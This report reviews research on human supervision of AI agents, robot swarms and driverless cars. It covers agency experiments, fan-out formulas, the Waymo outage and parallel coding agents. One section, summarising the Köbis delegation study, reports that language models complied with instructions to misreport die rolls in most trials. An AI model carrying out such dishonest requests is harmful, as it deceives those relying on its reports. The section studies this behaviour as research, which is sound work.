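A supervisor who works through a lead agent is further from the result than Caspar's commanders were. *Action and perception in social contexts*, by Pfister and colleagues, describes experiments in which a leader's keypress prompted a follower to act. Caspar and colleagues report that neither leaders nor followers showed binding for the final outcome, but they object that these leaders had very little power because they could press only one key.

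In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) compared commanders who decided for themselves with intermediaries who passed on the experimenter's order. The commanders' orders went either to a human or to a simple machine, which pressed the button to deliver a shock. Binding, the timing measure of agency, was about the same for commanders and intermediaries, whether a human or a machine pressed the button, although one of the brain responses to the shocks was larger when a machine delivered them. The researchers had expected intermediaries to feel less agency than commanders. They had also thought that a machine might strengthen the commander's sense of agency, because responsibility is harder to share with a device than with another human.

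In a separate brain-scanning study, 23 participants watched the victim's hand twitch. Regions that researchers associate with empathy responded equally in commanders and intermediaries, and less than in people who had delivered the shocks themselves. That last group came from an earlier experiment with a matching design, so the comparison is between different people. Activity in a brain region is also an indirect sign of what someone feels.

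The commander made every decision and the intermediary made none, yet their time estimates were similar. At face value, this counts against the idea that a supervisor keeps a sense of authorship by making the important decisions, but time estimates may not be affected by whether a person made the decision.

### What does binding measure?

Several researchers now think that intentional binding has less to do with intention than its name implies. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes an experiment in which people passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. The perceived interval between the press and its effect shrank as much as when they pressed the button themselves. People may perceive any cause and its effect as close together in time, and a deliberate action may be just one such cause.

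This would explain the commanders' estimates in Experiment 1 fairly well. Whether they gave the order or only watched, they saw the same key press and heard the same tone, so their estimates should match. It would not explain the executors' estimates, which were shorter when they chose freely, even though they pressed the key in both conditions. So free choice seems to shorten the estimates, at least for the person who makes the movement.

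Woolford and Suzuki ran their own test with 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm and used it to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons, which produced a tone. They did this alone, then with a computer, then with a human partner, and repeated the cycle. The computer picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it. Human partners shared one cursor, which stayed midway between their two positions.

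At the end, students rated how far they had felt they were acting intentionally, from −3 to 3. The averages were 2.57 alone, when they had full control; 0.24 with a human; and −2.24 with the computer, which had pulled them through the movement. Their time estimates averaged about 495 milliseconds alone, 518 with a human and 488 with the computer, and the differences were not significant. If binding tracked the feeling of acting intentionally, the estimates should have been longest with the computer.

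Binding followed the ratings only among the human pairs. Students in those pairs who reported more agency gave shorter estimates, relative to their estimates when acting alone, and tended to be the partner whose hand moved first. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the effect of a movement. Their experiment had no condition without movement to serve as a baseline. The ratings are also crude, because students gave only one per condition at the end of the session, but the gap between 2.57 and −2.24 is too wide for that to explain.

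In a study by Obhi and Hall, which the review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* summarises, people who worked with a computer showed no binding even when they knew they had caused the tone. Le and colleagues found more binding with an artificial partner than without one. Researchers have therefore variously found binding with machine partners to be absent, unchanged and stronger.

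Binding is also no use for measuring the supervision of AI agents at work. Caspar and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that time estimates no longer reflect changes in the sense of agency when an effect comes more than about four seconds after an action, and an agent may take minutes or hours to finish a task. Researchers studying real supervisors will have to rely on ratings and on observing what they do. Binding is at best a clue about why delegated work might feel remote.

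### A partner who might act

Le and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to sharing a job with software. In their online game, participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. They lost fewer points by stopping it late than by stopping it early, but they lost the most if it turned red. In some rounds they played alone, and in others with "Bobby", a smiling cartoon face that they believed could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that stopped the circle in at most 30% of trials, and only when the circle was already large.

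The researchers looked only at trials in which the participant had acted. Pressing the key stopped the circle in the same way with or without Bobby, but participants felt less in control when he was there. Their average ratings of control, out of 100, fell from 68.7 alone to 63.5 with Bobby among the 123 people in the first experiment, and from 71.6 to 62.0 among the 102 in the second. The second experiment also had rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act, and the average rating in those was 69.7, close to the rating when alone. So even when Bobby had not acted, people felt less in control because he might have.

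Binding showed the opposite pattern. People judged the interval as shorter when Bobby could act, which would mean they felt more strongly that they had caused the effect. Le and colleagues suggest that acting is more of a choice when one could have left it to a partner. But the evidence for this half of the result is much weaker. With both experiments pooled, the data were only about three times as likely if the difference was real as if it was not, and in the second experiment binding was not reliably stronger when Bobby could act than when Bobby only watched.

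The ratings also do not measure actual control. In one condition of the first experiment, participants only watched the circle stop by itself. They rated their control at 32 out of 100, although they had none.

Like Bobby, an AI agent might handle a problem before the supervisor gets to it. If the drop in felt control carries over, a supervisor could feel like a bystander even when she steps in and her intervention works. Nobody knows whether the drop grows with each extra agent, because Bobby was the only other agent in the experiment.

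### Commanding a crowd

People seem to feel more in control when they have more followers, if those followers simply obey. Galang, Cracco and colleagues (2025), in *Sense of Agency During Group Control*, ran four experiments in which participants made virtual people clap or streetlamps turn on. Participants reported more agency when there were more followers. The fourth experiment showed that this effect depended mainly on the proportion of followers who seemed to respond, and much less on the size of the group. In two of the experiments, the effect was stronger with human-like figures than with lamps.

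This is compatible with the Bobby result because Bobby, unlike the clapping figures, could act on his own. AI agents resemble both, since they acknowledge an instruction at once, as the figures did, and then make choices that nobody specified.

These findings suggest that a supervisor would feel more in charge when 95 of her 100 agents confirm an instruction than when five out of ten do. But agents that confirm an instruction may still carry it out badly, and the five that don't respond may be the ones with access to the bank account. A dashboard that shows a green tick for each confirmation could make her feel more powerful without giving her more power, and friendly faces next to the ticks might add to the effect. A less pleasant but more useful interface would list the agents that have not responded and what each is allowed to do.

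A much older experiment made people feel some control over another person's hands. In *Vicarious agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) had participants watch themselves in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward, with hands where the participants' own would have been. When participants heard an instruction before each movement, they reported feeling more control over the hands. They also had stronger skin responses when somebody then snapped a rubber band on the other person's wrist. Instructions that came after the movement had no such effect.

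AI agents often present a plan and then carry it out, so the supervisor also gets a preview followed by a matching action. She may feel that she directed something she only read about. Plans are still useful because they let her object before anything happens. But users who say they feel in control may not be, so designers can test the feature better by putting a mistake in the plan and counting how many users catch it.

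All of these tasks were over in seconds. Participants had one simple decision to make, could usually see the effect at once, and had nothing to maintain or defend afterwards. A supervisor of AI agents may work with the same team for months, learn its habits, read its logs and lose her job over its mistakes. Any of these could strengthen her sense of ownership or weaken it, and we can't tell which from these experiments. They do establish that people's sense of control can rise or fall while their actual control stays the same. There is no obvious reason why this would change when the work is longer and harder to follow.

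### Blaming the wrong adviser

Feeling responsible helps people little if they can't tell what went wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people correct themselves when they have two AI advisers and the consequences of a decision take time to appear. Thirty people each played six rounds of a naval game, and the researchers analysed data from 26 of them. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes per round, the player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. DefenseAI recommended how many to send to defend, and OffenseAI recommended how many to send to attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide and could overrule either program.

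Both advisers gave imperfect advice, but the defensive advice mattered more. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but DefenseAI tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy appeared. The timing of attacks made comparatively little difference, so a player who lost should have changed how she defended.

After a bad game, players who had been attacking early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They were much less likely to switch after a good game. Players who suffered heavy losses also became more cautious in general, although holding back defenders would have served them better despite feeling riskier. Parakh and Feigh interpret these changes as misplaced blame, in which players could not tell which decision or adviser had caused the loss and so corrected the wrong one.

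The evidence for how players behaved is stronger than the evidence that they were assigning blame. The researchers asked players after each game how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had given bad advice, but did not analyse the answers, so they inferred blame from what players did next. A player might delay her attack to keep aircraft in reserve without blaming OffenseAI, and the researchers mention a similar motive. The "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest in these games. The researchers made many comparisons with 26 players, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its details.

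The running score was on the screen throughout the game, so players could see that they were losing, but they could not tell from it which of their earlier decisions was responsible. A supervisor's display with a running estimate of profit would have left the marketplace seller with the same problem. She would have seen that something was wrong on the night her prices collapsed, but not whether to correct the pricing agent, the negotiation agent or the sales agent. She might well have picked the negotiation agent, because it was the one visibly giving money away, and the misread discount would have stayed in the system.

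Parakh and Feigh recommend feedback that shows how much each decision contributed to the result. With AI agents, the seller could produce this feedback fairly directly, at least when the work can be rerun. The seller could replay the night on a copy of the shop, correct one agent's decision at a time, and see which correction saves the money. The result would be approximate, because agents can act differently on each run and simulated buyers are not real ones, but it would be better than guessing from the sales chart.

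### Stating a goal instead of a rule

Under the conductor framing, supervisors should set goals and leave the methods to the agents. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that one way of doing this can increase dishonesty. Participants saw ten die rolls in private, so anyone could cheat, and they earned more for reporting higher numbers. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report 2", choose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, or turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

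About 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who used the dial. In a second study, with 801 participants, people could decline to delegate. About half did, and the pattern was nearly identical among those who delegated.

Köbis and colleagues argue that this happens because most people dislike thinking of themselves as cheats. A person who writes "if it is a 2, report 6" can't avoid knowing what she has asked for, whereas a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The experiment shows that dial users asked for more cheating than rule writers, but it can't show that they felt less responsible, because the researchers did not measure how responsible participants felt.

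The scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The dial had seven settings, and anyone who didn't set it all the way to "maximize accuracy" counted as at least a partial cheat, including people who may not have been sure what a middle setting would do. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the contrast.

A more important limit comes from the third study, in which 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as supervisors of AI agents usually do. The writers classified about 25% of their instructions as requests for cheating, while independent readers classified 40% that way. Both figures are much closer to the result for explicit rules than to the roughly 85% for the dial. The researchers also detected no increase in requests for cheating when people wrote to a machine rather than a human.

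The risk of dishonesty seems greatest when the interface lets people ask for more profit without putting the request into words, and the experiments don't show that everyone who states only a goal is inviting dishonesty. If the marketplace offered the seller a slider from "fair" to "aggressive", she could get misleading advertisements without having asked for them. When she has to write the instruction herself, she at least has to read what she is asking for. But a written goal can still be vague enough to let people deny that they asked for dishonesty. "Be tougher", which the seller's brother typed into the negotiation agent's settings, is almost as vague as a slider setting.

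Cheating also depends on whether the receiver goes along with a dishonest request. About half of the human executors who were told to cheat fully refused, although they would have earned more by complying. Köbis and colleagues gave such instructions to four language models, and three of them (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied 98% of the time. Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Newer models have replaced all four and may behave differently. But while a supervisor can count on some people to object to a bad goal, she should find out whether her agents would object before she relies on them to do so.

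The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced cheating less than a statement that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. That statement worked best at the end of the user's instruction. The seller could likewise end her sales goal with a list of things the agents must never do, such as describing a used coat as new. Köbis and colleagues call such specific prohibitions the least scalable of the remedies they tried, since somebody has to anticipate each kind of cheating and write it down for every task.

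## One operator for many robots or driverless cars

A supervisor who feels fully responsible for her agents can still run out of time for them. Robotics researchers studied this limit long before anyone had teams of AI agents to supervise. They call it fan-out, the number of machines one person can operate before performance falls below an acceptable level. Unlike software agents, robots and driverless cars get stuck on trees and at traffic lights, but they divide a supervisor's attention in much the same way.

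### How many robots one person can handle

The usual formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They imagine a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the operator gives it and stops at the first tree or rock. Neglect time is how long the robot can be left alone before its progress drops below the minimum the operator will accept. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again, including time spent thinking.

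Suppose a robot runs for 9 minutes on its own and then needs 1 minute of attention. The cycle lasts 10 minutes and uses a tenth of the operator's time, so 10 robots use all of it. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the robot she is dealing with while the others run. If each interaction takes 3 minutes instead of 1, the formula gives 9 ÷ 3 + 1, or 4 robots. For her to supervise 10 again, each robot would have to run unaided for 27 minutes.

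Some ways of raising neglect time don't help. A slower robot takes longer to reach the tree, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator ends up with less free time. The same could happen to someone who writes a ten-page specification for every agent.

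In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tried to confirm the formula with simulated robots. They first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random starting place and goal, and timing how long it kept making progress. These figures were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it only short trips because they did not trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood then measured how long robots actually worked between instructions instead. A machine's abilities limit how long it can work alone, but how much of that time a supervisor uses depends on her trust in it.

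They also suggested that interaction time has four parts. The operator looks over all the robots and picks one, recalls what it was doing, works out what it should do next, and gives the command. The first part takes longer with more robots, and the second takes longer when the robots are in different situations. So the interaction time in the formula depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is supposed to predict. For example, if the 1-minute interaction grows by 6 seconds for every robot the operator looks over, her limit falls from 10 robots to 6.

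### Time that machines spend waiting

A robot that needs help may not get it at once, because the operator is busy with another robot or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Fan-out counts only robots that are performing acceptably, so waiting for attention lowers it even though a waiting robot takes none of the operator's time. If the robot with 9 minutes of neglect time and 1 minute of interaction time also waits 2 minutes for attention, the formula gives 9 ÷ 3 + 1, which is again 4. Cummings and Mitchell offer this as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a particular person could manage.

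An experiment tested the idea on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. They were split into four groups of three, each with different software. One group used a plain table of times and tasks, and another used a timeline. The third had a timeline that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. In the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Counting waiting time cut the predicted capacity in the busier of two half-hour sessions by between 36% and 67%, with the smallest drop for the version with the veto.

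Problems nobody had noticed accounted for 63% of the delay in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Cummings and Mitchell put a delay in this category if a drone had a problem while its operator was doing nothing. These operators had time to respond but didn't know they needed to, so a better alarm would have helped them more than a colleague would.

The recommendations backfired in the busier session. Operators who received them became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods the software predicted and overlooked drones already in trouble. Only three people used each version, so this is just a hint. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, give a general reason to take it seriously: adding automation to monitor the automation gives the user another system to monitor.

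### What the formula leaves out

Both versions of the formula assume that the machines are alike and do not affect one another, but Olsen and Goodrich mention that robots starting from the same corner run into each other. Crowding can keep an extra robot from increasing the work done, and it may also shorten the time the operator can neglect the others. The marketplace seller's agents affect one another too, so she might be able to manage ten agents in ten separate shops but not five in the same shop.

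The formula also uses averages. Ten robots that each need one minute of the operator's time in every ten are manageable if they take turns, but if all ten stop at once, the last one waits nine minutes. It counts every minute of waiting as equally bad, whether the robot is stopped in an empty field or blocking an ambulance.

### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, although these formulas together suggest that the task is hopeless. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried it in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held six field exercises in mock towns that the army uses for training. The paper reports on one team's work at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

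The robots, small ground vehicles and drones, had to search the town, deal with simulated enemies and bombs, and find a target. On 16 November one commander had 91 real vehicles and later another 30 simulated ones, and sent out 103 different vehicles during the two-hour shift. Two days later, two commanders shared the team's largest swarm, which had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, and sent out 110. So "a hundred robots" includes simulated ones, and they were not all moving at the same time.

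The commander, who could not see the swarm, viewed a three-dimensional model of the town in a virtual-reality headset and gave orders called tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place without an order. The team also wrote whole mission plans in advance and tested them in simulation. The commander then started each phase with a signal. At one point the commander prepared a single tactic for nearly 60 vehicles.

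The commander got around the fan-out limit because one interaction could start dozens of robots, whereas Olsen and Goodrich's formula assumes a separate interaction with each one. Cook and Smallman, who interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems, expected supervisors' work to change similarly, from monitoring vehicles and sensors to monitoring a mission's goals and progress. They also noted that earlier military attempts to give each operator more aircraft had limited success.

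Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how fast and how loudly the commander spoke. A meter recorded the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening effort. Every five seconds, the researchers combined these estimates with an assumed value for visual effort into a score from 0 to 100. They counted 60 or more as overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 scores, or about 3%, reached that level. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

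Overload was more frequent than average on 16 November, while important visitors invited by DARPA were watching. The team launched as much of the swarm as it could at once, and 16% of the estimates from those 35 minutes showed overload. Vehicles leaving together blocked each other's way. Commanders normally gave them time to sort this out by themselves, but the commander that day stepped in early to get the swarm moving, and each extra order added to the workload.

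The longest spell of overload came the next day, when hardly anything was moving. The mobile network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders to a swarm of 30 simulated vehicles through a system that the team had just restarted. Later in the shift, the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour. The display stopped showing where they were, and some of the older models began to fall out of the sky. Colleagues urged the commander to call the drones back, but the commander couldn't do so until the position data returned a few minutes later. One of the commanders said they were "flying blind" on another occasion, when the data ran at least half a minute late.

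Commanders also lost the benefit of group orders when they could not trust the software to choose the right vehicles. In some shifts the software did not distinguish simulated drones from real ones, and crew members were walking near the real ones. One commander had to select the simulated drones one by one, knowing that a mistake could hurt someone, and described feeling "red lined". In effect, the original formula applied again, because the commander needed one interaction for each robot.

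The workload figures are approximate. Stress raises the heart rate, which made the commanders' physical effort look greater than it was. The noise meter failed during every shift. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual effort from a model of a different task. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, well below the estimated 47. A more basic limitation is that all of these figures measure effort, and a person with a comfortable workload can still miss something.

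Both commanders had also helped to build the system and had worked on it for four years. Others on the team changed batteries, watched for safety and told the commander which buildings to search. The exercise is evidence that an expert with a crew can direct about a hundred robots for up to about three hours. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams calls the work a first step towards the data that companies would need before one person could be responsible for a large fleet of delivery drones, and says it is not "a final solution".

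Her group has since been developing systems that adapt to the commander, according to Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics*. In an earlier laboratory test, software that adjusted its share of the work to the operator's estimated workload improved performance. This should help when the commander simply has a lot to do. It may help less in a case like the network failure, where the commander was overloaded because the automation had stopped working and could not take over any work.

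Adding a second person had mixed results. When the two commanders divided the town, one said the workload fell, and estimates of that workload also fell. The other felt busier because of the talking and because it was hard to tell whose order had caused something near the boundary. Nobody measured the second commander's workload that day.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo (2026) reported that, as of 17 February, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some of the American staff form an emergency team that responds to collisions, deals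 with the police and arranges towing.

That makes about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants work much as in a call centre, answering questions that the cars send when their software's confidence is low, rather than each watching 43 cars. This removes much of the delay that Cummings and Mitchell found, because nobody has to notice that a car needs help. It also makes the queue more important. If an answer took one minute, 70 assistants working without a break could help each car once every 43 minutes on average.

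Waymo's remote assistants give advice, but the car's software makes the decision and can reject that advice, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its staff have never driven a car remotely on American roads. Some US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' article of the same title (2026).

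An assistant therefore has less authority than the seller approving a discount, whose agent can't overrule her. But a car may stand still until the assistant answers, so a slow assistant can hold it up even without being able to steer it. Bad advice can matter too. TechYes (2026) mentions a handful of safety incidents involving remote assistants, including one in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus in Austin. Senator Markey sent Waymo and six other companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene and how long the connection takes. He then asked the federal road safety agency to investigate, and his office says he is working on legislation to restrict how companies use remote operators.

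### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a human assistant to confirm its choice at these junctions. The outage led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the late answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

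SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a public hearing the following March, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The same surge delayed answers on the hotline that Waymo keeps for the city's emergency staff, and one response took almost an hour.

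Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation supports him. The company introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It had since put many more cars on the road. One car stopping for confirmation would have bothered hardly anybody, but when many cars stop at once, the same precaution can block the whole fleet.

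The cars also got in each other's way, which the fan-out formula doesn't account for. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free particular cars first. This is hard to do if assistants treat each car as a separate case. An assistant could give a car good advice to go ahead, but the car would still be stuck if another robotaxi was blocking it.

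Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of questions by removing a human check. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can manage without it, although Waymo doesn't say how many of them an assistant had confirmed. But Missy Cummings, who helped to devise the waiting-time correction, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

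### Why the average hides the queue

A well-staffed service can fail like this. Suppose a company has 15 assistants, and each clears one request a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive every minute, so the assistants are busy two-thirds of the time. Then the power fails in one district, and 300 requests arrive in 5 minutes. The assistants clear 75 of them and leave 225 waiting. Afterwards, ordinary demand again takes up 10 of the assistants, so the other 5 need 45 minutes to clear the backlog.

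The power cut barely changes the assistants' average workload, raising the share of the day they are busy from 66.7% to 67.8%. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A manager who used that figure as a limit would find both days acceptable, even though some passengers sat in a stationary car for three-quarters of an hour on the day of the power cut.

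The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that each car needs help independently of the others. In a power cut, they all need help for the same reason. AI agents are prone to the same problem. If the seller's agents all depend on one payment service, they will all need her on the day it breaks down, even if each one rarely needs her otherwise.

### Preparing for everyone to ask at once

The company in the example could hire more people or let one person answer many identical requests at once. If 200 of the 300 cars request permission to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, one assistant can answer for the whole district.

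| Invented example | Requests waiting after 5 minutes | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 assistants | 225 | 45 minutes |
| 30 assistants | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 15 assistants, one decision for 200 cars | 25 | 5 minutes |

The single decision helps more than doubling the staff would, for the same reason that tactics worked in OFFSET. It also keeps human judgement involved, which training the cars to stop sending requests would not. However, a wrong answer is now applied 200 times. An assistant who gives such an order should therefore see which cars it covers and be able to exclude some, such as those at junctions where police are directing traffic. The order should also expire when the power comes back. The seller could use the same kind of command to freeze all prices on every site until she has found out what went wrong.

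Assistants should handle the remaining requests by urgency, not in order of arrival. Otherwise, if the 225th car in the queue is blocking a fire station, it may stand there for 45 minutes while assistants help cars that are merely late. Waymo told the hearing that it has created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. The ranking has to reflect what a car is obstructing, which the car may not detect, so the fire service needs a way to move a car up the list. The ranking should also consider which cars are trapping others. For AI agents, a request from an agent about to send money should come before ten requests about which font to use, even if those ten arrived first.

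Whatever the order, some machines will have to wait, so what they do in the meantime matters. Koopman says that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. That is safe for one car on a quiet street, but not for hundreds in the middle of a city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. The San Francisco outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so the default can't depend on an instruction from headquarters. A car that has had no answer after a minute or two could pull over if there is a safe place. In OFFSET, drones that had finished their task or that a simulated enemy had disabled flew back to the launch area without an order, which spared the commander dozens of decisions. An agent waiting for the seller could keep the last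 price she approved and make no new offers. She would lose some sales, but the agent would not commit her to anything.

Staffing is the most expensive part. To answer all 300 requests within the 5 minutes they arrive in, the company would need 60 assistants, and on a normal day 50 of them would have nothing to do. Few companies would pay for that, and the idle staff would get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned. A company could instead train other employees to help at short notice, and stop sending cars into a district once the queue passes a set length. Waymo paused its service in December, but only after the backlog had formed. With a limit on the queue, the number of cars on the road would depend on how many the assistants could help on a bad day.

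People outside Waymo can't tell from a worldwide average whether it has enough staff. At the March hearing, San Francisco's supervisors asked the company for the ratio of remote operators to operating cars, how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, and when it would be able to respond faster. Its representatives declined to say.

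## Software developers who run several coding agents at once

A developer who supervises several coding agents has to keep dealing with what each one produced, because all their work ends up in one program, whereas a Waymo assistant can forget a car once it is moving again. Developers probably also have more practice at supervising agents than anyone else. In the customer traffic sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions.

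### A session with three agents

Suppose a developer at the seller's marketplace wants to make price pages load faster, let sellers change many prices at once, and show a clearer message when a search finds nothing. She writes a ticket for each change, describing the job and the conditions the result must meet. She gives each ticket to a separate agent with its own copy of the code, so that one agent's half-finished work can't break another's. A window for each agent shows the commands it runs, the files it changes and any questions it has for her. When an agent finishes, it submits a pull request, a proposed change with every added and deleted line marked. She reads it, sends it back if something is wrong, and otherwise merges it into the shared code.

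Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*, and eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. They ran several agents mostly to fill the time they would have spent waiting for one. By their own estimates, they did 45% of their coding with several agents, 49% with one and 6% without AI.

The developer can also hand the whole list to a lead agent. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes an experimental feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which a lead agent starts the others and they all share a task list. A task can't start until the tasks it depends on are complete. The developer can watch each agent in its own pane and send it messages directly. For risky work, she can require an agent to submit a plan before it changes anything, but the lead agent approves the plan, using criteria she supplies,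 such as rejecting any plan without tests.

The status display can be wrong. Osmani warns that agents sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which holds up every task that depends on it. Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed kept all their windows in view, but someone absorbed in one session would still overlook a question in another. Developers most reliably missed questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. One developer came back to a window and could not remember what the instructions had been. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators lost most of their time in a similar way, to problems that nobody had noticed.

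### Changes that work until someone combines them

The three pull requests might each be correct and still break the shop when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that fits the marketplace. To speed up the price pages, one agent stores a copy of each price the first time somebody looks it up. It also changes the existing price-editing function to delete the stored copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, another agent, which has no information about the stored copies, writes a function that changes many prices at once by writing them straight to the database. When a seller uses this function to cut a price from $100 to $80, buyers still see $100.

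Neither agent made a mistake in the code it could see. Each change passes its own tests, and the developer could read both pull requests line by line without finding an error. The merging software reports no conflict either, because it only detects overlapping edits.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) sorts conflicts by when they appear. A textual conflict stops the merge. A build conflict appears when the merged code fails to compile or fails automatic checks. A semantic conflict, like the one over prices, gets through both stages, and the program runs but does the wrong thing.

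*AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges for more than 107,000 pull requests by coding agents and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of them. The dataset has no human-written pull requests from the same projects, so it can't show whether agents cause more conflicts than humans do. It also leaves out semantic conflicts, which developers are most likely to miss.

Nobody knows how common such clashes are. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of related changes that people had made to Django, a widely used web framework, and had agents do the two jobs in each pair separately. In only one of 834 runs, combining the agents' changes broke something that had worked separately. But people had already reviewed and merged the original changes, and had probably removed most of the clashes along the way. The researchers then constructed tasks in which one change altered code that the other agent had to use.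 These tasks failed in 105 of 108 runs. So clashes reliably cause trouble, but the experiment can't show how often they arise in ordinary work.

In a repeat of the constructed tasks, the agent also received a short message describing the other change, which prevented failure in 89 of the 108 runs. This is promising, but the message described a finished change, and agents working at the same time would have only plans or half-written code to share. The experiments also covered only two changes at once, and some failures may occur only when three changes are combined.

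The developer's best protection is to test the combined code, with at least one test that changes a price by every route and then checks what buyers see. She is unlikely to think of that test unless she knows that one agent added stored copies while another is writing prices.

### How developers check the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, researchers at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents in their everyday jobs (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company. All 17 used agents at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and they report the findings in that order.

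Much of the supervision happened before the agent started. Some developers wrote standing instructions about the project or lists of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. Developers then planned the job with the agent, questioned its proposals and cut the work into pieces small enough to test separately. When an agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer would give up and write the few crucial lines of code by hand.

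The developers rarely watched the agents work. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning, and those who looked at the logs only skimmed them. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a job taking unusually long. Two found correcting an agent halfway through inefficient and unreliable, and one preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

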